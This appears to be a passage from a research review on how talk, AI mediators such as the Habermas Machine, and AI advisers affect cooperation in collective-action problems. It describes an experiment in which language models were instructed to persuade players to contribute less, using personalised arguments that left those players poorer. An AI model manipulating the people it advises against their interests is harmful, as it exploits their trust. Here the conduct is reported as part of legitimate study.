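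Promises are the most studied explanation. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, used a game in which one player can trust a partner with money, and the partner can repay the trust or keep most of the money. Before the first player decides, the partner may send a free message. They found evidence that people try to live up to what they think others expect of them, because they would feel guilty otherwise. On this account, a promise works only by raising the other person's expectations, so a household that had promised nothing would be just as reluctant to disappoint neighbours who mistakenly expected the same thing.

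Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the effect of a promise from the effect of the expectation it creates by giving some players a new partner after messages had been exchanged. These players could see what someone else had promised the new partner, who did not know about the swap and still expected the money. If only expectations mattered, players would have honoured a stranger's promise as faithfully as their own. They did not, and Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their word for its own sake. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a rerun of the 2006 game under stricter anonymity, which should reduce any worry about what the experimenter would think. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original.

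Researchers can test whether group identity explains the effect of talking by changing who benefits from the contributions. In the 1980s the psychologist Robyn Dawes and two colleagues let people talk in a group, then told some of them that their contributions would go to a different group. Talking raised contributions when the money stayed within the group that had talked, but not when it went to the other group. A general rise in goodwill doesn't easily explain this difference.

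Norms are rules that people in a group expect one another to follow. Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, describes an experiment that compared rules people make for themselves with a rule imposed from outside. The participants were Colombian villagers who depended on forests. In five villages, people could talk before deciding how long to spend harvesting. In five others, the experimenters imposed the ideal limit, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection and a private penalty for exceeding it. The villagers under the imposed limit took more from the forest than those who had only talked. A 1 in 16 chance of inspection is a weak threat, so the experiment shows little about strict enforcement, but a poor rural area can expect about that much inspection.

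Talk may also help people spot likely defectors. Some experimenters test this by letting people see and hear the others but not answer, so that they cannot exchange promises. Spotting defectors helps most when people can refuse to deal with those they distrust. Ostrom's 2009 paper describes a computer simulation in which players carried symbols that others could learn to trust, and could decline to play. Cooperation became fairly common among 100 players, but was less common among 1,000 unless they had more symbols to go by.

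### Conditional cooperators

Many people will contribute if enough others do, but not otherwise. Economists call them conditional cooperators. Suppose that in the village that builds its dike bit by bit, a household that doesn't pay feels ashamed when others do, and the shame is as bad as losing 100 euros for each neighbour who paid. Each neighbour's payment also brings the household 100 euros of protection, so the shame exactly cancels what it gains from their payments.

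| Neighbours who pay | Household pays | Does not pay, no shame | Does not pay, ashamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −500 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| 6 | 100 | 600 | 0 |
| 9 | 400 | 900 | 0 |

The ashamed household does better by paying if at least six neighbours pay. If all ten households are like this, everybody paying is an equilibrium and so is nobody paying, which makes it an assurance problem even though the contractor's terms have not changed. Talk can now make a difference, because a household that expects more than five neighbours to pay will pay too. To expect that, it must think each neighbour is more than about 56% likely to pay, compared with 94.5% under the all-or-nothing contractor.

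The dike can be built even if some households never pay. If three will never pay, each of the other seven still sees six neighbours paying and ends up 100 euros better off. If four refuse, the remaining six gain nothing by paying and have no reason to start. One more free rider can therefore decide whether the dike is built, so it helps to know who the free riders are.

Dawes and his colleagues found that people who had promised to contribute cooperated more only in groups where everyone had promised. Balliet and Van Lange (2012) note that people who trust others, or expect them to cooperate, generally cooperate more themselves. That correlation does not prove that the expectation comes first, since generous people may assume that others are like them.

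### Aumann's objection

Cheap talk ought to be easier to defend in an assurance problem. Economists had tended either to assume that talk would lead people to the best equilibrium or to dismiss it because it was cheap. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) rejects both views and asks when such a message deserves belief.

My promise to pay is self-committing if believing it would make you pay, and your paying would make me want to pay. The economist Joseph Farrell argued that people should believe such messages. In a plain free-rider problem, a promise to pay is not self-committing, because the more you believe me, the more I gain by breaking it.

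The game theorist Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that this is not enough. His example is a version of the stag hunt, in which two hunters must cooperate to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | A gets 9, B gets 9 | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
| **A hunts hare** | A gets 8, B gets 0 | A gets 7, B gets 7 |

Both hunting stag is the better equilibrium, but a hunter should go after the stag only if more than 87.5% sure that the other will too. Suppose A says "I'll hunt stag". If A means it, A wants B to hunt stag, because A then gets 9 instead of 0. If A plans to hunt hare, A still wants B to hunt stag, because A then gets 8 instead of 7. A would say the same thing either way, so B learns nothing from hearing it. In Aumann's view, to be credible the message must also be self-signalling, meaning that A would want B to believe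 it only if it were true.

*A Test of Aumann's Conjecture*, a working paper by the economist Gary Charness, recounts a reply from Farrell that depends on when A decides. If A has already chosen hare, A has every reason to lie. But if A speaks before deciding, A can reason that B will probably believe the message, in which case A gets 9 from hunting stag and 8 from hunting hare. Farrell and Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that talk would work anyway.

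*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested this with real players, and talk led them to the better outcome when the message came before the choice. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) gives Aumann more support. Its players drifted to the worse equilibrium without talk and moved towards the better one with it, though how far depended on the payoffs. Agreements were fragile when each player wanted the other to cooperate, whatever that player planned to do. So talk helps in assurance problems, but less when a player can gain by lying.

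Some assurance problems give people no reason to lie about what they will do. With the all-or-nothing contractor, a household that keeps its money gets 0 whether or not its neighbours pay, so it gains nothing by falsely promising to pay. The AI company that says it would slow down if its rivals did is closer to Aumann's hunter, who does have a reason to lie.

Watching what people do can sometimes replace listening to them. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* reports an experiment in which players in three different games received a message from their opponent, saw the opponent's previous move, or got neither. Both kinds of information helped, but neither worked perfectly, and which worked better depended on the game.

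### Where talk stops working

Talk works less well when people have more to gain by breaking an agreement. Players with 25 tokens, who could take much more from the shared market than players with 10, broke their agreements more than twice as often. All of them were playing for small sums, while the mackerel states are arguing over whole fishing industries, so talk may do less to hold those states to an agreement.

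Groups that can talk cope fairly well with inequality, at least in the laboratory. Ostrom's 2005 book describes a version of the commons game in which four players had 24 tokens and four had 8, so they had to agree on shares as well as a total. They still did nearly as well as players with equal endowments, perhaps because they had an obvious rule. When the experimenters assigned the large endowments at random, two thirds of the choices were 8 tokens, the same for rich and poor. The villagers on the slope and on the low ground, by contrast, have two reasonable rules to choose from.

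Talk helps much less when some of the players can't take part. In another version that Ostrom describes, six of the eight players could talk, while the other two were isolated and could take as much as they liked. The six reached an agreement 31% of the time, compared with 95% when all eight talked. When they did agree, half of their choices broke the agreement, and the group got 6% of the possible gain. Any of the six who cheated could blame the outsiders. Only three groups played under these conditions, so the exact numbers may not be reliable. But when the two outsiders had to stay between 4 and 12 tokens, the groups did as well as when all eight talked. A deal among four mackerel states, with Russia setting its own quota, looks much more like the version without limits.

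Balliet found that talk helped larger groups more than smaller ones, but even a large group in a laboratory fits in one room. In a town of 50,000, nobody can scold everyone, and it is harder to connect people's reputations to what they did.

Players in the commons game mostly kept their word even though they chose in secret, but they had first talked face to face. When people communicate only by typing, talk loses more than half of its effect on cooperation.

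In *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas*, strangers could make public statements before playing an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some forms of communication did not increase cooperation, and cooperation fell when players could publicly commit to an action. The cause is not obvious, but the result is a good reason not to assume that more formal pledges work better.

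A little evidence links generosity in these games to restraint outside them. In a study described in Ostrom's Nobel lecture, fishers on a lake in north-eastern Brazil played a game in which they could contribute to a common fund. Those who gave more also fished with wider-meshed nets, which let young fish escape.

### What an AI-mediated format may keep or remove

An AI-mediated format could preserve some of the things that make talk work and lose others:

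- Everyone whose choice affects the result takes part. AI could improve on this, because a program can talk with far more people than fit round a table.
- People understand which joint plan is best. A program can explain this well, though in the groups that concern us they mostly know already.
- They make promises themselves, about their own conduct. Endorsing a text that a program has drafted is not obviously a promise to do anything, and Vanberg's swapped players felt less bound by promises they had not made.
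- Each person hears the others promise and knows that they all heard it too. A private conversation with an AI system removes this, unless the system then shows everyone what the others have undertaken.
- They see faces and hear voices, which typing removes.
- They come to think of themselves as a group. Nobody should expect that to happen when each of them talks only to a machine, but an AI mediator that passes their words back and forth may preserve some of it.
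- They find out afterwards whether people kept the agreement, and they meet again, so that somebody can complain. A single online session followed by a report leaves this out.
- They choose their own rules and penalties, which they can still do if the AI system only proposes options.
- The person who talks is the person who decides. Ministers who talk in London have to persuade fishing fleets at home, and a resident who endorses a statement about a dike may not own the land it would stand on.

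## AI mediators that write statements a group can agree on

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of it with 5,734 people in the UK. Participants write to the program, not to each other, and it drafts a group statement that they might all endorse. This setup removes several things that made talk effective in the commons game, such as seeing faces, making promises and scolding cheats.

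### How the Habermas Machine works

A group of about five people receives a question about British public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One round takes about 15 minutes.

1. Each person has five minutes to write a private opinion, usually a position with some reasons. The average length is 65 words.
2. From all the opinions, a language model drafts 16 candidate statements.
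3. A smaller model predicts how each person would rank the 16 candidates, given what that person wrote.
4. The program treats the predicted rankings as ballots, holds an election and keeps the winner. It repeats the process a few times, so that people have several winners to compare.
5. The participants rate and rank these winners themselves, and the program finds the group's favourite under the same voting rule.
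6. Each person privately writes a critique of the favourite.
7. The program drafts revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and the favourite, and the participants rank those too.
8. Each person chooses between the best first draft and the best revision.

Suppose five of the households in the dike village try this, and the model drafts only three candidates:

- A: "We should build the dike and share the cost equally."
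- B: "We should build the dike, and households on low ground should pay more."
- C: "We should build the dike and find a fair way to share the cost."

The smaller model predicts these rankings:

| Households | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two up the slope | B | C | A |
| Two on low ground | A | C | B |
| One halfway up | C | A | B |

The machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the candidates two at a time. C beats A by three to two because the upland households and the one halfway up prefer it. C also beats B by three to two, with the support of the lowland households and the one halfway up. C therefore wins, although it would come last with one vote if only first choices counted. When no candidate beats all the others, the method compares chains of victories and rates each chain by its narrowest victory.

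The method also handles near-copies, which are likely when one model drafts 16 texts on the same opinions. If the model had written C twice in slightly different words, both versions would still beat A and B, whereas counting first choices could split C's support between the two versions.

The weak point is the prediction. If the smaller model wrongly expects the household halfway up to prefer A to C, A beats both rivals and the villagers may never see C or get to vote on it. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will*, point out that the machine infers people's preferences at this stage instead of asking for them. Tessler and several colleagues acknowledge in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) that such models may be less accurate for people who do not write in standard English. They suggest showing participants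 the predictions so that people can correct them.

C wins here partly because it leaves out who pays what, the only thing the households disagree about. The real statements were longer and had more content than this. Still, the election favours whatever most people rank above the alternatives, and a statement can achieve that by leaving out the point in dispute. The 2026 essay contains a similar warning that aiming for endorsement in much larger groups might produce short, bland statements.

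### The 2024 experiments

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators had some training and earned a bonus whenever the group liked their statement best. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers controlled for length. The margin was modest, the human mediators were amateurs, and the comparison left out the critique round. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries and no better at including the minority's view.

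The critiques helped. In three larger experiments, people preferred the revised statement to the first draft about two-thirds of the time. To check whether people simply like whatever comes last, the researchers compared revisions that used the critiques with revisions that ignored them, and people preferred the ones that used them.

Participants also changed their minds a little. The researchers measured a group's agreement as the percentage of members on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five moves the score by 40 points, so the average gain equals one such change in every five discussions. In the first of the three experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

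Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and their agreement did not change. So the convergence came from more than learning what the others thought. It may not have needed an AI system, though, because groups converged by a similar amount in the rounds that human mediators won.

The AI mediator's statements reflected the minority's opinions at least in proportion to its size. The researchers estimated how much each side had shaped a group statement, using software that places a text on a scale between "agree" and "disagree". In divided groups, the minority made up 29% of members on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in first drafts and 0.36 in revised statements. Participants still moved towards the majority's view more often than away from it.

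Most participants came from an online recruitment site, so the team also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. The assembly considered nine questions over three weekly sessions, without the expert testimony that a real assembly would hear. Agreement rose about as much as in the earlier experiments. Support for reducing the prison population went from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country went from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit did not change.

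All of these results come from people's stated opinions, including how strongly they endorsed a statement, which statement they preferred, how good they thought its argument was, and what they thought about the issue before and after. Participants did not have to pay for the higher minimum wage that 85% of the assembly came to support, or do anything else about it. Tessler and colleagues call common ground "a precursor to collective action", which is plausible, but they did not test whether any action followed.

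The Habermas Machine uses a language model from 2022, and a current one would probably write better statements. That would raise the endorsement scores, but it would not provide any more evidence of what people do afterward.

### Opinion mapping with Polis and similar platforms

Some platforms look for agreement without drafting a group statement. On Polis, the tool behind Taiwan's vTaiwan consultations, people submit short statements and vote on each other's. The software groups people who vote alike and shows how many groups there are, which statements divide them and which unite them. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts showing the shape of a disagreement, as Polis does, with distilling one consensus statement.

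A platform can then rank the statements by how well they bridge the groups. One simple rule scores each statement by its lowest support in any group. Suppose 80 villagers live on low ground and 20 live up the slope. "The village should build the dike this year" gets 90% support on low ground and 20% up the slope. "Nobody should pay more than the dike is worth to them" gets 65% and 60%. The first statement would lead an ordinary poll by 76% to 64%, but under the bridging rule the second leads by 60% to 20%.

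Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, combined this sort of mapping with a language model during the war in Gaza. Between April and July 2024 they worked with more than 100 civil society peacebuilders: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Each group first held its own dialogue, and then all three held a joint one. Participants answered questions anonymously, in their own languages, and voted on one another's answers. The language model condensed the answers with the broadest support into a few clear statements, which representatives of each side checked. The final vote used no AI, so that anyone could see where the totals came from.

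Five joint demands to world leaders each won at least 90% support on every side. The three sides together ranked "An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" first. The participants already worked for peace, so the figures are weak evidence of what Israelis and Palestinians in general think. But few of those involved had known they agreed. The organisers recall that, when they began, most people around them thought meaningful common ground was unlikely.

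### Trials in which people still talk to one another

An AI system can also prepare people for a discussion without taking part in it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) reported a trial with 1,173 people in the United States, in 391 groups of three. Everyone read a short, neutral briefing on one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people to work in order to receive Medicaid (public health insurance), or letting police use live facial recognition. For the next seven minutes, some chatted with an AI system that avoided taking sides and asked what they thought, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how somebody on the other side might reason. Others answered much the same questions alone, in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Then each group discussed its policy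 in a typed chat.

The researchers scored the chats for the quality of the reasons people gave, the respect they showed, and their efforts to find agreement. Groups whose members had talked with the AI system scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than groups that had reflected alone. The first difference means that about 62% of the AI-prepared groups did better than the median video group. The gain appeared only in groups whose members initially disagreed. Reflecting alone had no detectable effect on the discussion, and it left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did.

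The same language model held the reflective conversations and graded the discussions, so the scores should be treated with some caution. The researchers compared its grades with a second model's and checked 108 messages by hand, which helps, but the model could still favour the style of reasoning it had encouraged.

The AI system changed when people's opinions moved, but not how far they moved overall. About 30% of those who talked with it had shifted their position before the discussion began, compared with 17% of those who watched the video, but the video groups caught up once they started talking. After the discussion, the most extreme members of the AI-prepared groups had also moved closest together. This looks like a promising way to improve discussion, and it keeps the direct contact that the Habermas Machine removes. But the participants were anonymous strangers with nothing to carry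 out afterwards, so the trial could measure talk and attitudes but not action.

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three to pick the best of three job candidates. Everyone knew four facts about each candidate, and each member privately knew two more. The facts each member could see pointed to a different candidate, so the group could find the best one only by pooling the private facts. An AI facilitator that didn't know the answer summarised the chat, prompted quiet members and challenged early agreement. With the facilitator, 52 of 92 groups unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 15 of 46 without it.

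This effect is large, but the task was purely a knowledge problem. All three members earned a bonus if they all chose the best candidate, so once they knew who it was, nobody had a reason to choose anyone else.

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, studied groups closer to the ones that concern us, because their decisions moved real money. In two studies, 879 people in groups of three discussed how to divide donations among charities, with $7,200 at stake in all. A group's choice counted more when its members agreed more closely. AI facilitation did not significantly increase agreement, although people preferred the facilitated discussions and said they felt more included. Groups without a facilitator already agreed so well after five minutes of chat that there was little room for improvement. The money belonged to the experimenters, so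 members lost nothing personally by giving way on a favourite charity.

### From endorsing to acting

None of these studies followed people to see whether they kept to what they had agreed. The best evidence on the step from opinion to action comes from research on persuasion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, in which an AI system tried to persuade people to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. In the second experiment, those who had talked with the persuader were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than those who had chatted with an AI system about something neutral.

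The researchers then compared different models and styles of persuasion. In both experiments, the correlation between how much a version changed opinions and how many signatures it won was close to zero. Filling the conversation with facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The correlations are based on only 15 and 8 versions, so a moderate link could have gone undetected. Even so, the pattern makes it risky to use an endorsement score to predict what people will do.

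The AI system changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures it won came mostly from people who already did. This is encouraging for groups whose members already agree on a solution but have not acted. However, signing a petition takes a minute or two, and a signature, unlike a 600-euro payment towards an all-or-nothing dike, keeps its value when a neighbour refuses to take part.

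### Failures that a shared statement can fix

A shared statement is most useful when people are willing to act but hide it, like the households that would all give up a strip of the village green. A secret ballot works only after somebody has thought of a proposal and dared to put it forward. An AI mediator can do both without exposing anyone. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* mentions the possibility of an AI system suggesting a plan of action that no participant has yet proposed. If the households privately endorse the plan and the result is then posted on the village noticeboard, no obstacle remains. Posting the result matters as much as drafting the plan, because it makes the result common knowledge.

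An agreed statement also helps when everyone is ready to act but there are several good ways to do it. The dike could run past the mill or past the church, and either route would work if all ten households backed it. The economist Thomas Schelling called an option a focal point if people settle on it because each expects the others to. A statement that names the route, the price and the day of payment could serve as a focal point. Statement C won the election but could not serve as one, because a household that endorses it still doesn't know what to do.

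Endorsement is not enough to solve the rest of the assurance problem. If the contractor needs every payment, a sensible household keeps its money even when all ten households endorse a precise plan and each is 90% likely to act on it. The dike would not get built, even though the mediator would be very successful by the standards of the 2024 experiments.

An agreed statement does even less to prevent free riding. A household can sincerely endorse "everyone should pay 600 euros" and want the other nine to pay, yet still gain 500 euros by not paying itself. A statement might change the behavior of conditional cooperators, who pay if they expect enough others to, because strong endorsement could convince them that enough others will.

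When a group disagrees about how to split a cost, a mediator can usefully write down what its members agree on and what they don't, but the households on the slope will still want to pay nothing.

A statement also cannot make next year's road repair worth doing once the dike is up. When the people who agree lack authority, their statement can only be a message to those who have it. The Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders could not order a ceasefire, but their partner organisation, the Alliance for Middle East Peace, lobbies governments. Konya and colleagues chose the topics by asking the Alliance what it could use. The result was a joint letter, a rare case in which the shared statement was itself the collective action the group set out to take.

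### Whether people who write to a machine are deliberating

Several critics deny that the Habermas Machine supports deliberation. Participants write separately to a program, so they do not answer one another or have to defend their views to people who reject them. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that aiming for consensus may conflict with deliberation. On Volpe's reading, Habermas never meant discussion to steer towards consensus. People are supposed to speak for themselves and respond to reasons, whether or not they agree.

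The ratings don't show why people endorse a text. Five people may do so because they understand one another's reasons, or because the model found a wording that each can accept for a different reason. Uplanders who expect "fair" to mean paying nothing and lowlanders who expect it to mean equal shares would both approve C.

A better test would measure whether people's reasons and conclusions fit together across the group. Flechtner (2026) does this in *The Deliberative Deficit* with the Deliberative Reason Index. Before and after a discussion, each person rates a list of considerations and ranks the policy options. A group scores well if any two members agree about the policies roughly as much as they agree about the considerations. So a group can score well and still disagree sharply, provided its members understand why they disagree. In 19 citizens' assemblies and similar events, the index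 usually rose when the deliberation went well. Tessler et al. (2024) did not use the index, which would be a natural addition to any repeat of their experiments.

Flechtner applied the index to discussions among language models only. The models were as polite as human participants and gave reasons as well, but their scores barely improved, and they began with about a third of the diversity of views found in human assemblies. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave AI agents the opening answers of real people in 100 groups that had worked on a logic puzzle. Depending on the model's settings, the AI groups reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups. These findings are strong reasons not to let models stand in for participants, but they count for less against the Habermas Machine,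 where people write the opinions and critiques and vote on the results.

As the objection says, the participants do not deliberate with one another in the ordinary sense. How much that matters depends on what the statement is for. A council that wants to know what residents could accept may not need them to debate it. The households that have to pay for the dike probably do need to hear one another, because experiments have traced much of the effect of talk on cooperation to promises and a sense of belonging to a group.

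In the 2026 essay, the machine's designers write that it is "not intended to produce binding policies on its own", and they see it mostly as a step before a vote or a negotiation. People can criticise, change or reject its drafts, and the common ground it is meant to find is what participants accept for the sake of the discussion, even if they do not personally believe it. The designers assume that people report their opinions sincerely, and do not know whether participants would still do so with real political stakes. They add that a policy with broad support in principle may fail in practice if the people who must carry it out do not trust one another. People who have only written to a machine have had little chance to build that trust.

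## AI advisers in games where people must pay for a common good

The studies of AI mediators recorded what people endorsed, said or signed. Other researchers have put AI systems into games played for money, where a player can agree that everyone should contribute and still contribute nothing. The AI system often advises players on how much to give.

### A flood game with six conditions

*AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest of these experiments. The 1,283 participants, recruited online, played in groups of five that faced a fictional flood in each of five rounds. Every round, each player received 10 tokens, worth 5 cents each, and chose how many to give to a common pool.

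If the five players gave at least 30 tokens in total, there was no flood and everyone kept the rest of their tokens. If they gave less, there was an 80% chance that a flood would wipe out everyone's remaining tokens for that round. Players did not get their gifts back in either case. They saw the group's total after each round but not what each person had given, and they could not talk to one another. When somebody dropped out, the target fell by six tokens, and the researchers discarded any game left with fewer than three players.

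They assigned whole groups at random to one of six conditions:

1. In the control condition, players made a single choice in each round.
2. With a static message, players made a first choice, read a short text recommending high contributions, and then confirmed or changed the choice.
3. With a cooperative AI adviser, players made a first choice, typed back and forth with a language model for at least 30 seconds, and then made a final choice. The researchers had instructed the model to get them to give more.
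4. A personalised cooperative adviser did the same, but adapted its arguments to the player's answers on an earlier test.
5. A selfish AI adviser worked like the cooperative one, with instructions to get players to give less.
6. A personalised selfish adviser combined those instructions with the test results.

The researchers classified people as cooperative, individualistic or competitive by having them choose between ways of splitting money with a stranger. Nobody in the sample was classified as competitive. The researchers told the personalised cooperative adviser to speak to cooperative players about duty to the team, and to tell individualistic players that giving would insure their own money. They told the selfish version to warn cooperative players that others would exploit them, and to persuade individualistic players that every token they gave was money lost.

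### When giving pays

The flood game differs from a plain free-rider problem because a player's best choice depends on what the others give. Suppose the other four players give 6 tokens each, or 24 in total. A fifth player who also gives 6 brings the total to 30 and keeps 4 tokens for certain. A fifth player who gives nothing keeps all 10 only if the group is lucky, which is worth 2 tokens on average, so giving is the better choice. If nobody else gives anything, one player cannot reach 30 alone, so giving nothing is best.

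| Total from the other four | Average kept after giving 6 | Average kept after giving nothing | Best gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 2 | 0 |
| 22 | 0.8 | 2 | 0 or 8 (both keep 2) |
| 24 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 27 | 4 | 2 | 3 (keeps 7) |
| 30 | 4 | 10 | 0 |

It is therefore an equilibrium for nobody to give anything, and so is any set of gifts that adds up to exactly 30, provided nobody gives more than 8. A player who had to give 9 for the group to reach 30 would keep 1 token, but could get 2 on average by giving nothing. Five players can reach 30 on these terms in 976 ways. In one, each player gives 6 tokens. In another, the gifts are 8, 8, 8, 6 and 0, and none of the four who contribute can gain by giving less.

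This makes the flood game closer to an assurance problem than to pure free riding, though players may still disagree over shares. If a player thinks the other four will either give 24 tokens in total or fall hopelessly short, giving 6 is the better bet when the chance of the 24 is above 37.5%. Even a selfish player therefore has reason to give if they are moderately hopeful. The threshold was 60% for the contractor who builds the whole dike or nothing.

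A fixed number of rounds undermines cooperation less here than in a plain free-rider problem, because a player who expects 24 tokens from the others in round five still does best by giving 6.

### What the advisers changed

| Condition | Targets met out of five | Average gift (tokens) | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.75 | 6.30 | $0.68 |
| Static message | 3.76 | 6.35 | $0.70 |
| Cooperative AI adviser | 4.29 | 6.62 | $0.72 |
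| Cooperative AI adviser, personalised | 4.20 | 6.57 | $0.71 |
| Selfish AI adviser | 2.54 | 5.62 | $0.54 |
| Selfish AI adviser, personalised | 2.04 | 5.41 | $0.49 |

For comparison with the last column, players who each gave 6 tokens in every round would meet all five targets and earn a bonus of $1.00. Players who never gave anything would earn an average of 50 cents from the lucky rounds.

The cooperative advisers raised the average gift by only about a third of a token, but groups met about 0.5 more targets per game. This happened because the control groups were already close to the target. An average gift of 6.30 makes 31.5 tokens in a full group, so a small change in either direction decided whether groups met the target in many rounds. The static message made almost no difference over the whole game.

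The selfish advisers made their own clients poorer. Players who talked with the personalised version still gave more than half of their tokens, but in most rounds they did not get the flood defence they were paying for. They earned 49 cents, about what they would have earned by giving nothing.

Personality seems to have mattered, though the researchers had few people of some types and treat these estimates as uncertain. Among cooperative players, only the selfish advisers changed contributions from the control level. Among individualistic players, the personalised cooperative adviser raised contributions. This second result makes sense given the payoffs, because when the rest of the group is near the target, the insurance argument is sound even for someone who cares only about money.

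### Why the cooperative effect faded and the selfish one lasted

The advisers spoke to players in every round. The cooperative advisers' effect was strongest in the first round and faded soon afterwards, while the selfish advisers' effect stayed significant to the end. Møller and colleagues did not test why. They mention that players may have tired of the advice. However, the share of players who wrote to the adviser did not fall significantly over the game, and tiredness should have weakened the selfish advisers' effect as well.

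The payoffs suggest a better explanation. A player who expects 24 tokens from the other four does best to give 6. If an adviser convinces her that the others will give 27, she does best to give 3, and if it convinces her that they will give only 20, she does best to give nothing. Optimism and pessimism about the others both lower her best gift. Cooperative advice therefore undermines itself, because when a group starts to collect 33 tokens, each member will see the total and notice that there are three to spare. One player whom the adviser had urged to give less reasoned this way about a round in which an 8-token gift had helped the group reach 31, writing that "7 may still work and leave us at 30".

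Players do not resist selfish advice in this way. Once a group has fallen well short, a player who expects the same again is right to give little. A warning that the others would not do their part was also partly true by the time a player read it, because the other four members were talking to the same kind of adviser, which made them less likely to contribute.

The two effects are also closer in size than they look. The selfish advisers usually suggested cuts of two or three tokens, while the cooperative ones asked for about one more. The control groups met 3.75 targets, so groups with cooperative advisers could gain at most 1.25, while those with selfish advisers could lose 3.75. The cooperative advisers secured 43% and 36% of the possible gain, and the selfish ones caused 32% and 46% of the possible loss. Møller and colleagues worry that selfish behaviour may be easier to entrench than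 cooperative behaviour. That may be true, but a fair test would start with groups that usually miss their targets.

### Information, editing and summaries

Møller and colleagues contrast their result with several experiments in which AI systems did little or nothing to increase cooperation. They suggest that many of these systems failed because they supplied information or prompted strategic reasoning without trying to persuade anybody. One of the experiments is *Norms in Conflict: Why AI Advisors Fail to Improve Human Coordination* (2026), by the economists Zhongheng Qiao, Alex Tabarrok, Robertas Zubrickas and Timothy Cason. Møller and colleagues describe its AI advisers as a remedy for missing information.

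In *Just You, Me, and ChatGPT*, a Princeton thesis, Dempsey (2026) let pairs of people write to each other before playing a series of games. In one condition, a language model edited the messages for tone and clarity. In another, it summarised them and pointed out opportunities for mutual benefit.

Editing lowered payoffs in games that depend on trust, most of all in prisoner's dilemmas where defecting was very tempting. It had no overall effect in coordination games, where the players' interests largely agree, though it may have helped in the stag hunt. Summaries had no overall effect in either group of games. But both editing and summaries improved payoffs when the original messages were in poor English.

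Editing plausibly removes evidence of sincerity. When two people have a reason to cheat each other, a reader looks for that evidence, but promises polished by a model look much the same whoever wrote them. Clarity helps when neither has a reason to cheat, because the reader only needs to understand the message. Even without the summaries, the players could see from the payoffs that they would both gain by cooperating.

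### Knowing that others may consult AI

Advice can also affect people who never receive any. *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) reports an online experiment with 241 people from the University of Bonn's pool of volunteers. They played two games once each in groups of four, and in both games each player had 20 coins to keep or contribute. Everyone ended up with 20 coins if nobody contributed and 32 if everybody contributed everything.

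In the public goods game, every token in the group account paid 0.4 coins to each of the four members. A contributor gave up one coin per token and got back 0.4, whatever the others did, so this was a free-rider problem. In the weakest-link game, players contributed hours, and each member received 1.6 coins for every hour the lowest contributor put in. Any contribution level was an equilibrium if all four members chose it, so this was an assurance problem.

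The researchers told players in their two main conditions not to use AI. In one condition, they added that the other three group members had the same instruction. In the other, they said that the ban did not cover everyone, so some group members might be consulting AI. This sentence lowered the average contribution to the public good by 22%, from 9.53 tokens to 7.39. In the weakest-link game, it lowered the average by 18%, from 12.62 hours to 10.40.

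Atella-Suri and Kube had predicted the first result and the opposite of the second. They thought people would expect AI to show the others that full effort was best for everybody, and would trust those others more. With about 80 people in each condition, both falls are only narrowly significant by the usual test. The result is striking but needs repeating with more people.

The suspicion that others might use AI did not produce more free riders, who made up 12% of players in one condition and 13% in the other. Most people in both conditions remained conditional cooperators, but they became less responsive. For each extra token that the others gave on average, they were willing to add 0.94 when nobody could use AI and about 0.80 when somebody might. Players also felt less close to group members who might use AI, and in the public goods game they thought the others would regard a smaller contribution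 as acceptable.

Giving people their own AI did not restore cooperation. People who were free to use it, and knew that others might also be free to, gave 7.06 tokens and 10.84 hours.

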